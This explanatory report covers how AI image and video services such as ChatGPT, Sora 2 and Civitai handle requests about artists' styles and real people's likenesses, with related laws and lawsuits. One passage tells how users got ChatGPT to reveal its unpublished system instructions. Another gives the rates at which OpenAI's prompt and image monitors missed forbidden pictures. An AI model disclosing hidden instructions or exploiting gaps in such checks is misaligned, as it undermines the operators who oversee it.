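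In April 2026, DeviantArt still offered DreamUp and still required users to credit other artists when they published pictures inspired by them. It also reserved the right to block words and phrases that lead to content against its terms. There seems to be no public count of the artists' names on the list of blocked terms, so it is hard to say how many artists the list has helped.

### OpenAI's rule on living artists

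When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3 in autumn 2023, it announced that the generator would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. This policy was separate from OpenAI's form for opting out of training. Artists didn't have to apply for the refusal, so in principle it covered Vennick as well as Rutkowski. But the software had to recognise a name as belonging to a living artist, which is much easier when the artist is famous.

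In early 2024, users got ChatGPT to reveal instructions that went further. The instructions barred the chatbot from imitating artists or studios whose latest work dated from after 1912, and required it to replace the artist's name with a description of the style. OpenAI hadn't published them, but several users obtained much the same text. The image model would then receive a request for something like the artist's look, without the name. This might satisfy an artist who doesn't want her name used as a prompt, but not one who objects to the imitation.

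In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into the GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as significantly more capable than DALL·E 3 and able to transform pictures that users upload. In *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (2025), O'Brien and Parvini quote OpenAI as promising a "conservative approach" to imitating individual artists, including refusing requests for a living artist's style.

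OpenAI presumably limited its rule to living artists because they have customers to lose. But such a rule stops protecting an artist's work when the artist dies, a painful moment for the family. The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in early October 2022, and within a day a former game developer had released a model that imitated his style, calling it a homage. Under a rule like OpenAI's, a generator that would have blocked imitations of Kim in September could have allowed them after his death.

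### Studio Ghibli

Within days of the new generator's release, people were using it to make photographs look like scenes from films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. Janu Lingeswaran, an entrepreneur in Germany, uploaded a picture of his cat and liked the result enough to consider hanging it on the wall. Others restyled images of the Turkish pistol shooter Yusuf Dikeç at the 2024 Olympics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture.

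OpenAI said that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". A studio's style does differ from an artist's, since hundreds of people draw an animated film and Ghibli's films don't all look alike. Isao Takahata's *My Neighbors the Yamadas*, for example, resembles a loose watercolour sketch. But users mostly got what O'Brien and Parvini call the distinct style of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, who was 84 and still alive. If OpenAI applied its rule as written, it would block a request that named Miyazaki but could produce nearly the same picture for one that named his studio. By the same logic, Vennick could lose her protection if she traded as Vennick Studio.

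ChatGPT didn't apply even this distinction reliably. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* first reported that the chatbot had stopped making Ghibli-style pictures and was citing copyright. In the website's tests, however, some attempts produced a warning and others produced a picture. The article suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction.

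That is plausible. ChatGPT's language model handles a request before any picture appears, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. It can refuse for a reason that matches no rule OpenAI ever wrote. Such refusals also do little to stop anyone who tries again. If ChatGPT refused a request at random 70 percent of the time, the chance of getting at least one picture in three attempts would be

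1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66 percent. An artist who types her own name once and gets a refusal has therefore learned very little about how well the service protects her.

Ghibli hadn't commented when O'Brien and Parvini wrote their article, but many people circulated Miyazaki's 2016 remark that a demonstration of AI animation was "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a writhing body that dragged itself along by its head, which reminded him of a disabled friend, and not to generated pictures in Ghibli's style. But he also said he would never wish to use the technology in his work.

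### What OpenAI's filters look for

OpenAI has since replaced that generator with ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, and 2.5, released in September. It published a system card for each model, describing its risks and the tests of its safeguards. Both cards describe three points at which a request can be blocked.

First, software checks the user's request before it reaches the image generator. Version 2.0 used classifiers trained to recognise forbidden requests, while version 2.5 uses a language model. Second, a separate AI model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. Version 2.5 also considers an uploaded picture together with the prompt, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. Third, the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

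OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for version 2.0 reports how well the checks worked on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI let the generator make the pictures, used an automated grader to flag the ones that broke its policies, and then worked out whether the checks would have caught them. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request first and can search the web.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
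|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policies | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The prompt check alone would have missed more than half of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode. Adding the image check helped a great deal because the two tended to miss different pictures. If their failures were completely unrelated, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate failure rates:

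(1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) = 0.029

That is 2.9 percent for standard mode, and the same calculation gives about 12 percent for thinking mode. The actual figures are only slightly higher.

These results are a good argument for checking pictures as well as prompts, but they concern OpenAI's safety categories, and neither card mentions imitating artists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, with the main version of the model, 0.52 percent of the prompts meant to produce sexual content led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The figure was 0.64 percent for violence and gore and 1.09 percent overall. The card also gives figures for hate, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and other wrongdoing, and for a mixed category that includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. It has no category for artists' styles, though it does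 mention style as a selling point, since users can now change a picture's style while keeping more of its details.

So the cards don't show how often ChatGPT refuses a living artist's name, or whether the rule from March 2025 still applies. OpenAI could easily measure the refusals by trying a few thousand names several times each. Measuring how many of the pictures it does generate imitate the artist would be harder, because graders agree less about style than about nudity.

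### The New Yorker's cartoonists

The country singer Dolly Parton and the British actor Tim Curry both died in August 2026. A Parton fan asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook, where it spread widely. It showed the two of them entering heaven arm in arm. In the corner was the signature "BLOPER", which belongs to Brendan Loper, who draws for the magazine but had no part in making the cartoon. He first heard about it from his twin brother, and then strangers began asking whether it was his, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism.

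Someone had already warned Loper in May about another generated picture with his signature, and over the summer he found more on Reddit. Deck, quoted in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), documented more than 15 New Yorker cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT had reproduced. Many of the examples came from online forums, including pictures signed with the names of Emily Flake, Harry Bliss and Pat Byrnes. Deck's own tests produced the signatures of George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg. Steinberg died in 1999, so a rule about living artists wouldn't have covered him.

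The Parton fan hadn't asked for a signature. The most likely explanation is that nearly every New Yorker cartoon has one, so a model trained on enough of them learns that a few letters in the corner are part of the style, along with the single panel and the caption underneath.

OpenAI declined to explain how its models might have taken in the signatures. The magazine's owner, Condé Nast, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but the terms aren't public. A spokesperson for The New Yorker told Deck that the magazine had never allowed any developer of language models to train on its cartoons, and that its standard freelance contracts don't let it license them for that purpose. OpenAI may have collected the cartoons anyway or found them elsewhere. Deck notes that cartoons regularly circulate on blogs and social media without a licence, which raises the same problem as the copies of Vennick's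 ferry.

After Deck contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to show a warning when people asked for New Yorker-style cartoons: "This prompt may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content." The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* quotes this as OpenAI's reply to Nieman Lab and adds that the company had done nothing about the problem. TechSpot attributes the warning to ChatGPT, which fits the wording better. ChatGPT was still signing some generic cartoons with the names of real New Yorker cartoonists when Deck's article came out.

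This is what one would expect if OpenAI changed the filter but not the model. The filter can react to the words "New Yorker", but a request for a cartoon about two dogs in a waiting room contains nothing for it to block, and the model still has whatever connection it learned between cartoons and signatures. Blocking Loper's name, as DreamUp might have done, wouldn't have helped either, because the Parton fan's prompt didn't include it.

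The case also weakens a common defence of filters, that they stop ordinary users even if determined ones get around them. The Parton fan wanted a tribute to a singer and wasn't trying to get around anything, but got a forged signature as well.

OpenAI's check on finished pictures seems better suited to the problem, because software is much better at reading writing, such as a signature, than at recognising a style. The check could compare any name in the picture with a list of cartoonists, although "BLOPER" is a pen name and many signatures are barely legible. It would be simpler to remove every signature the user hadn't asked for, and few users would miss them. But this would also remove some of the clearest evidence artists have that a model was trained on their work, and the model would still imitate their style as well as before.

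Loper knew that AI companies were using his work for training, but *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the faked signature felt "very much like a violation of my personhood". He told Deck that he signs only work he wants people to recognise as his, and called the signature a "certificate of authenticity". Hollie Mengert had felt much the same about finding her name on a model.

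A reader of The Daily Cartoonist objected that a photocopier can also copy a style and a signature. But a photocopier needs an original to copy, and the Parton fan had reportedly given ChatGPT only a sentence. Another reader, Mark Mayerson, suggested that cartoonists register their names and signatures as trademarks so that somebody would have to pay damages. That might work for signatures but would not protect style, and each artist would have to pay for the registration.

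### Individual artists and broad styles

Other companies have set different rules. Midjourney has long let users name artists in prompts, and a list of artists' names it compiled has since come up in a lawsuit. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbids violating intellectual property rights but has no separate rule about styles. Adobe trained the first version of its generator, Firefly, mainly on licensed stock pictures and works out of copyright. It also told contributors to its stock library not to submit AI-generated pictures made with prompts that named artists.

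OpenAI defended allowing studio styles by pointing to the "delightful and inspired original fan creations" that people had made. A better argument is that many styles don't belong to anyone. Film noir, manga and the newspaper cartoon all developed because people borrowed from one another, and copyright doesn't protect style, partly so that people can keep borrowing. A generator that refused every style with a recognisable source would be of little use. Lingeswaran's cat picture also seems to have harmed no one, since he was very unlikely to commission Studio Ghibli to draw it.

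The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators, objected that OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote its products. Her complaint holds even if no individual user did anything wrong. The trend for such pictures was excellent publicity for ChatGPT, and Altman joined in.

Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer at the firm Pryor Cashman, thought Ghibli-style pictures might still raise a copyright problem if they repeated specific elements of a frame from a film such as *Howl's Moving Castle*. He also asked whether OpenAI had a licence to train on the films. O'Brien and Parvini asked the company and got no answer.

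The New Yorker cartoonists have the strongest reply to the idea that nobody owns a broad style. The magazine's style is the work of a fairly small group of freelancers, and ChatGPT put some of their names on the images it generated. Jason Adam Katzenstein, who has drawn for the magazine for 12 years, told Deck that the aim was to make individual cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time". OpenAI may not have intended that, but an editor who wants a cheap cartoon now has an alternative to paying one of them.

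A more useful rule might therefore depend on whether identifiable people still make their living from a style, whatever name the user types. It would allow Impressionism but not New Yorker cartoons. Ghibli would be a harder case, though Miyazaki's part in it counts against allowing it. This rule would be harder to apply than one about living individuals, but it would fit that rule's apparent purpose. OpenAI's new warning was a step in this direction, since its 2025 statement seems to have allowed a magazine's style. OpenAI added the warning after a journalist got in touch, about five months after Loper first learned that ChatGPT was signing his name.

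## Removing real people: Sora 2 and Civitai

Requests not to depict a person are easier to act on than requests not to imitate a style, because faces are easier to check. A hosted service can also refuse to show any real person who hasn't given permission, but it can't refuse all styles by default because every picture has one.

OpenAI's Sora 2 and the model-sharing site Civitai show how much this advantage matters. Sora 2 made videos instead of still pictures, but its likeness rules are unusually well documented. It ran only on OpenAI's computers, whereas Civitai, which hosted the LoRA that imitated Greg Rutkowski, let people download add-on models and keep them.

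### Characters and people in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for making and sharing videos (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Studios had to opt out if they didn't want users to generate their characters, but living people had to opt in by recording their face and voice for a feature called cameos. The boxer Jake Paul opted in, and users made videos of him putting on colourful makeup and facing police over a fake hit-and-run (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, 2025).

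The two rules conflict when an actor is closely identified with a role. To keep Walter White, the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, out of videos, the studio would have had to opt out. But a video of White also shows the face of Bryan Cranston, who would have had to opt in.

The opt-out for characters lasted only days before Sam Altman announced that rightsholders would get more control, closer to the opt-in for people. By then users had made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. According to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the national executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, argued that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. For much the same reason, Spawning's critics had objected to asking artists to find their own pictures. Later in October OpenAI promised to block well-known characters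 from the app's public feed and take down existing videos that broke the rules.

### Bryan Cranston

Cranston had not opted in, but users generated his face and voice anyway while the app was still invite-only. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, OpenAI, the union, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association published a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The statement stressed that OpenAI had always required people to opt in. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

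If the policy was right from the start, the filters must have failed. The model had presumably learned Cranston's face from its training videos, and the cameo feature controlled only the official way of putting someone in a video. The statement doesn't include the prompts users typed. A filter that checked only for Cranston's name would have missed a request for Walter White.

The promises OpenAI made that month were of different kinds, and some are much easier to check than others.

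| Promise | Kind | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Living people must opt in | Policy, in place since launch | Read the rules |
| Stronger protection for people who haven't opted in | Filter | Try many prompts for many people |
| Quick replies to complaints | Procedure | Ask people who complained |
| No videos of Martin Luther King Jr. for the time being | Filter for one person | Try many prompts |
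| Estates can ask OpenAI not to allow a dead person's likeness | Policy, with an opt-out | Ask estates that applied |

The stronger filter was what Cranston needed most, but the statement gives no figures for it. OpenAI later published the share of forbidden pictures that its checks missed in ChatGPT's image generator, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure for how often Sora 2 depicted performers without permission. If users made 50,000 requests for an actor, a filter that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still let 50 videos through. Even under an opt-in rule, the actor would have to find those videos and complain, which is some of the work an opt-out requires.

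The agencies evidently doubted the opt-in. Earlier in October, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency had opted their clients out of Sora 2, which should have been unnecessary if nobody could appear without agreeing. They may have been concerned about characters as well as faces. United Talent Agency called the app "exploitation, not innovation", then signed the joint statement less than two weeks later. Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, said the case had a "positive resolution" but wanted the protections written into law.

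### Martin Luther King Jr.

Sora 2 initially let users depict historical figures, who couldn't opt in. Users made videos that altered Martin Luther King Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" speech and showed the children's television presenter Fred Rogers introducing the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged fans to stop sending her AI-generated videos of her father.

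King's daughter Bernice, who runs the King Center, objected to the videos of him. OpenAI paused all depictions of King in mid-October, a few days before the statement about Cranston. In a joint statement with King's estate, the company said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likenesses are used. Estates and other authorised representatives could now ask OpenAI to exclude someone. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that it wasn't clear how the company would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

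OpenAI gave the dead less protection than the living, as it did in its rule on artists' styles. This can reasonably be defended, since many historical figures have no one who could give permission, and requiring an opt-in for everyone who ever lived would rule out an educational video about Napoleon. But the procedure helps only families who know about it and can prove they speak for the estate. Families of the recently dead are the most likely to be hurt by such videos, and under the rule they had to discover the problem themselves before they could act.

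King's estate was also in an unusually strong legal position. Bernice King noted that many states let estates control a person's likeness after death, in some cases for up to 100 years. Georgia's highest court recognised such a right in 1982, in a case the King Center had brought against a company selling plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. Other states give heirs much less control.

### What became of the rules

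Sora closed before anyone outside OpenAI had shown whether the stronger filters worked. According to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut it down because it used too much computing power. The product has been unavailable since 26 April. Protecting performers was not the reason for the closure, but it removed likenesses more completely than any filter could, since users could no longer generate anyone. A company can do this only with a service it hosts, and the closure had no effect on videos already posted elsewhere.

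Sora may return under another owner. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had a plan to bring the model back. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head of research Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The start-up would turn Sora into a tool for professional film-makers. The two sides hadn't agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

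If another company buys Sora 2, it will probably have a model that can still draw Bryan Cranston, and will need its own filters. The 2025 joint statement doesn't mention a successor. It is also unclear what would happen to the permissions people gave OpenAI or the exclusions estates requested. Performers would be wise to raise these questions before a sale.

### Real people on Civitai

Until May 2025, Civitai was the main place to find add-ons that let open-weight models depict particular people, even celebrities whose likenesses a developer had removed.

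*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four-fifths of the models were LoRAs. Some model descriptions mentioned training on as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised training times as short as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

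The hundred most popular models accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so demand went well beyond a few film stars. More than 1,000 models had tags linking their subject to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Uploads were more concentrated, and one of the 2,804 uploaders posted 975 models.

In a separate sample of models based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labelled 2,083 models of real people by hand and judged that 96 percent depicted women. They found no sign that any of the subjects had consented. For ethical reasons, they did not make pictures with the models, so the study measures how many models were available and how often people downloaded them, but not what people made with them. The tags give some indication of this, since one in seven "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", although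 fewer than 1 percent had the tags "nude" or "nsfw".

The explicit tags may have been rare because of Civitai's rules. The site banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models of them, as long as the sample pictures followed that rule. Someone could therefore download a permitted model and use it at home to make pictures that Civitai would have removed. People could ask the site to take down models of themselves, but they had to find the models first.

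Civitai could have used its own data to find most of the add-ons that copied real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 33,804 of the site's add-ons, about 15 percent, had a "person of interest" flag, which marked them as copies of real people. The paper identified 8,243 of the subjects by name, and actors were the largest group. The site does not seem to have had a similar flag for add-ons that copied a living artist's style.

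Civitai also had a marketplace where users could offer small payments for models or pictures they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. In 323 of them, users wanted a real person's likeness, and 289 of those were of women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but the researchers still found some when they wrote their paper.

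Several requests show how hard it is to check consent. In three, the user claimed to be asking for a model of themselves. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the poster then said the pictures showed the poster's spouse. That may have been true, but the site had no way for the spouse to confirm it.

### The ban and the payment companies

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped users earning money from real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payment processor then cut it off anyway. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May 2025, after which users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

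On 22 May Civitai banned all models and pictures of real people, including innocuous ones. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be complete that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the EU's AI Act.

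Neither law required such a broad ban. The Take It Down Act deals with intimate pictures, and the AI Act's rules on deepfakes are mainly about labelling them. Laws may have made the payment companies more nervous, but the companies set the deadline, and in less than a week they obtained a stricter rule on likeness than any legislature had passed.

This is an uncomfortable way to make policy, because payment companies don't hold hearings and a ban that treats a cartoon of a president like a sexual deepfake also removes legitimate satire. But years of reporting and complaints had led only to partial rules that Civitai enforced inconsistently, so the people those models depicted had good reason to welcome the ban, whoever was behind it.

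Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might one day let likeness models return. The marketplace requests suggest this will be difficult, because a platform would have to confirm that the person who gave consent was the one in the training photographs.

### Where the models went

In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a time. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is more than either earlier count, probably because the site was still growing quickly. Users had uploaded nearly 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024.

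Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and a group of users organised to save as many as they could. They put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, often under names that didn't reveal whom they depicted. That is about a tenth of the total, counting only copies that a reporter could match to Civitai's records. The rest may be on private computers or other sites. Even so, a casual user probably had a much harder time finding a model of a particular actress after the ban.

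Other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, but 404 Media (2025) reported that by July it too was restricting depictions of real celebrities because of pressure from payment companies. Payment companies can therefore also put pressure on the commercial sites that models move to, though this has less effect on a site that doesn't depend on selling access to models.

Hawkins and colleagues thought that the likeness models they found on Hugging Face probably broke the site's ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited such models, and Hugging Face didn't answer the publication's questions.

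A year later the larger problem may have been general tools that can edit any photograph without an add-on for each person. Deleting every model of a named person would do little to stop them. A European watchdog tested nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Only 3 percent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger sample than these nine.

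### Artists' requests to Civitai

Since May 2025, Civitai's rules have required it to remove add-ons trained to depict real people, even if nobody complains. The announcement of the ban doesn't mention artists' styles. If someone posted an add-on trained on photographs of Orla Vennick, Civitai would have to remove it, but an add-on trained on her harbour prints could stay unless some other rule applied.

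If the page displayed copies of her prints, or the uploader shared them as training data, Vennick could send an ordinary copyright complaint about those pictures. It is much less certain that the add-on itself infringes her copyright. Wagner and Cetinic cite Gorwa and Veale's 2023 study of platform rules, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, as evidence of "weak responses to artists' consent concerns". There seems to be no public record of how many style models Civitai has removed at artists' request.

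Style add-ons are popular on Civitai. The most downloaded LoRA there in January 2025 was a collection of styles, with 520,245 downloads. Its title began "Not Artists Styles", so it may not copy any particular artist, but a moderator would have to compare its output with the work of many illustrators to be sure. Likenesses are quicker to check, since a moderator can tell in a few seconds whether a model depicts Harrison Ford.

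The payment companies are also unlikely to help. They objected to pornography and deepfakes, which could embarrass them or get them into legal trouble, but an imitation of Vennick's ink wash wouldn't do either.

### What the law asks of users, websites and toolmakers

Requests about likeness have some legal support, which may be why OpenAI and Civitai gave them more weight than requests about style. But these laws mostly apply to people who publish a picture and websites that host it, and seldom to whoever made the tool. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

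| Law or bill | Status | Person who publishes the picture | Website that hosts it | Maker of the generator or add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state publicity laws | In force, but differ by state | Usually liable only for commercial use | Depends on the state and the court | Usually no specific duty; Tennessee is an exception |
| Take It Down Act | In force | Commits a crime by knowingly publishing intimate pictures without consent | Must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty |
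| NO FAKES bill | Stalled in the US Senate | Would need a licence for a realistic replica, with exceptions | Would have to remove replicas and monitor for them | The 2025 version covered tools designed mainly to copy particular people |
| Danish bill | Introduced in October; parliament had still to approve it | Could not share lifelike imitations without consent, except for uses such as satire | Would have to remove unlawful ones quickly | No apparent duty |

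State publicity laws grew out of disputes over advertising, so they protect an actor whose face appears on a product better than a private person in a stranger's video. California extended its protection in September 2024 with two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, according to the union. One restricts contracts that let a studio replace a performer's work with a digital replica, and the other requires permission from a dead performer's estate for many uses of a replica in films and recordings. The laws give performers and estates more control over the people who use replicas, but they don't require a developer to remove anyone's likeness from its model.

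Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act went further by letting people sue someone who knowingly distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. This description fits an add-on of one actress almost exactly, but it fits Stable Diffusion and Sora 2 badly because their main purpose is to make pictures and videos of anything. It is unclear whether someone like Vennick could use the law against an uploader in another state. US courts also disagree on whether websites are immune from state publicity claims over what their users post.

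The Take It Down Act is narrower, but it gave platforms a firm deadline of 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. Fanvue, a site where creators sell subscriptions, published its procedure a week earlier. In *New Policy* (2026), Fanvue promises to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and to take reasonable steps to find similar copies and prevent re-uploads. A platform can meet these duties without changing or removing any model. If someone used an add-on to make an intimate picture of Vennick and posted it, she could get the picture removed under the Act. Because the add-on is a file of weights and not an intimate picture, it would stay online.

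The NO FAKES bill would come closest to a general right over one's likeness. According to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), it would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The right would not be limited to intimate pictures or advertising. Platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Ted Cruz blocked the bill in September, and it will have to start again if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

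The joint statement about Cranston prominently mentions OpenAI's support for the bill. That support is probably sincere, but it also serves the company's interests. The 2025 version covered only tools designed mainly to copy particular people. A bill like that would put more pressure on the person who uploads a Cranston add-on than on a company whose general video model can also draw him. OpenAI would still have duties for the videos on its own app, but it would not have to retrain or edit a model that had learned his face.

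Denmark's bill also targets the sharing of generated likenesses rather than the models that produce them, and neither bill covers style. If both passed, Vennick could object to a realistic video of herself painting a harbour, but not to a generated image of a harbour in her style.

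## The lawsuits over Stable Diffusion and Midjourney

Unlike most likeness laws, copyright can apply to the maker of a generator, because training a model requires copying pictures. Since 2023, artists, a picture agency and film studios have sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The courts have to decide whether copying the pictures for training was lawful and whether the trained weights are a copy of them. A company can deal with many complaints by adding a filter if the weights contain no copies, but if they do, the filter leaves the infringing copy in place.

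### The artists' class action

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023. Their complaint objected in part to pictures generated "in the style" of their work, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of it that October but let them amend it. The amended complaint added seven artists, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway, which the artists say helped train Stable Diffusion. It also replaced their right of publicity claims with claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, according to JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

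Orrick ruled on the motions to dismiss the new complaint on 12 August 2024. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim, so the artists still have to prove the claims he allowed. The table summarises the theories that survived, as set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Orrick hasn't yet had to consider what he would order if the artists won, so the last column gives only the remedies each theory would logically support.

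| Theory | What the artists allege | What an order could deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The companies copied their works to train the models | Payment for past copying, and use of the works in future training |
| Model | The trained model is itself a copy or adaptation of their works | The weights |
| Distribution | Distributing the model amounts to distributing their works | Downloads of the weights |
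| Induced infringement | Stability AI and Runway supplied a tool designed to make users infringe | How the companies design, offer and promote the model |
| False endorsement | Midjourney's use of artists' names suggests that they approve of it | Names in Midjourney's publicity |
| Trade dress | Midjourney profits when users copy an artist's distinctive look | Possibly what the generator draws |

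The training theory is the most straightforward, and neither Stability AI nor Runway asked Orrick to dismiss it in 2024. Their main defence will be fair use, which under American law allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, what the copying was for and how it affects the market for the original. If the artists won on this theory alone, they could get compensation, but the finished model wouldn't necessarily be illegal.

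The model theory would go further. The artists rely partly on a boast by Stability AI's Emad Mostaque that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. This can't be literally true. Stable Diffusion trained on about 2.3 billion pictures, so the file has room for

2,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,300,000,000 pictures ≈ 0.87 bytes per picture

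By Mostaque's figures, the originals averaged about 43,000 bytes each. Less than one byte per picture is too little to store a recognisable image, but a model can use far more of its capacity on some pictures than on others. The artists cite academic papers in which Stable Diffusion produced nearly identical versions of some training images. Orrick thought that was enough for now, and it didn't matter to him that a work might exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

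The theory is therefore plausible for some pictures, which is awkward in a class action on behalf of everyone whose work was in the training data. It matters most to DeviantArt, which didn't train Stable Diffusion but is accused of infringing copyright by copying the model into DreamUp. If the weights aren't a copy of anyone's pictures, that claim seems to have no basis. The same would be true of a similar claim against any other business that builds a product on someone else's model.

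To prove induced infringement, the artists must show that a company intended its users to infringe. Stability AI replied that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses, as the makers of video recorders once argued about their machines. Judge Orrick distinguished Stable Diffusion from video recorders because the artists allege that it was built largely from copyrighted works and draws on them whenever it runs. Based on those allegations, he found it plausible that the model was "created to facilitate that infringement by design". Stability AI says any reproduction of training images is a glitch.

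Rutkowski had little at stake in the copyright claims. In the version of the complaint that Orrick considered, the artists brought most of these claims on behalf of people who had registered their copyrights in the United States before the suit began, and Rutkowski wasn't one of them. After the ruling, he was left with the claims about Midjourney's use of his name and look. Many illustrators never register their copyrights, so a victory for Andersen might do little for them.

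Orrick has twice postponed the hearing on summary judgment, at which he could decide claims without a trial. In February 2026 he moved it from November to 17 February 2027, and in September he moved it to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At the same hearing, he will decide whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class. Orrick wrote that he doesn't expect to allow any more delays, but he hasn't set a trial date. The case will be more than four and a half years old by the time of the hearing. The models in the 2024 complaint, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Midjourney 5.2, are already well out of date.

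### Getty Images in London

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI in England over the same family of models. It had dropped much of its case by the end of the trial in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability AI blocked the prompts Getty had complained about, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Blocking those prompts was enough to end that part of the dispute, even though Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model.

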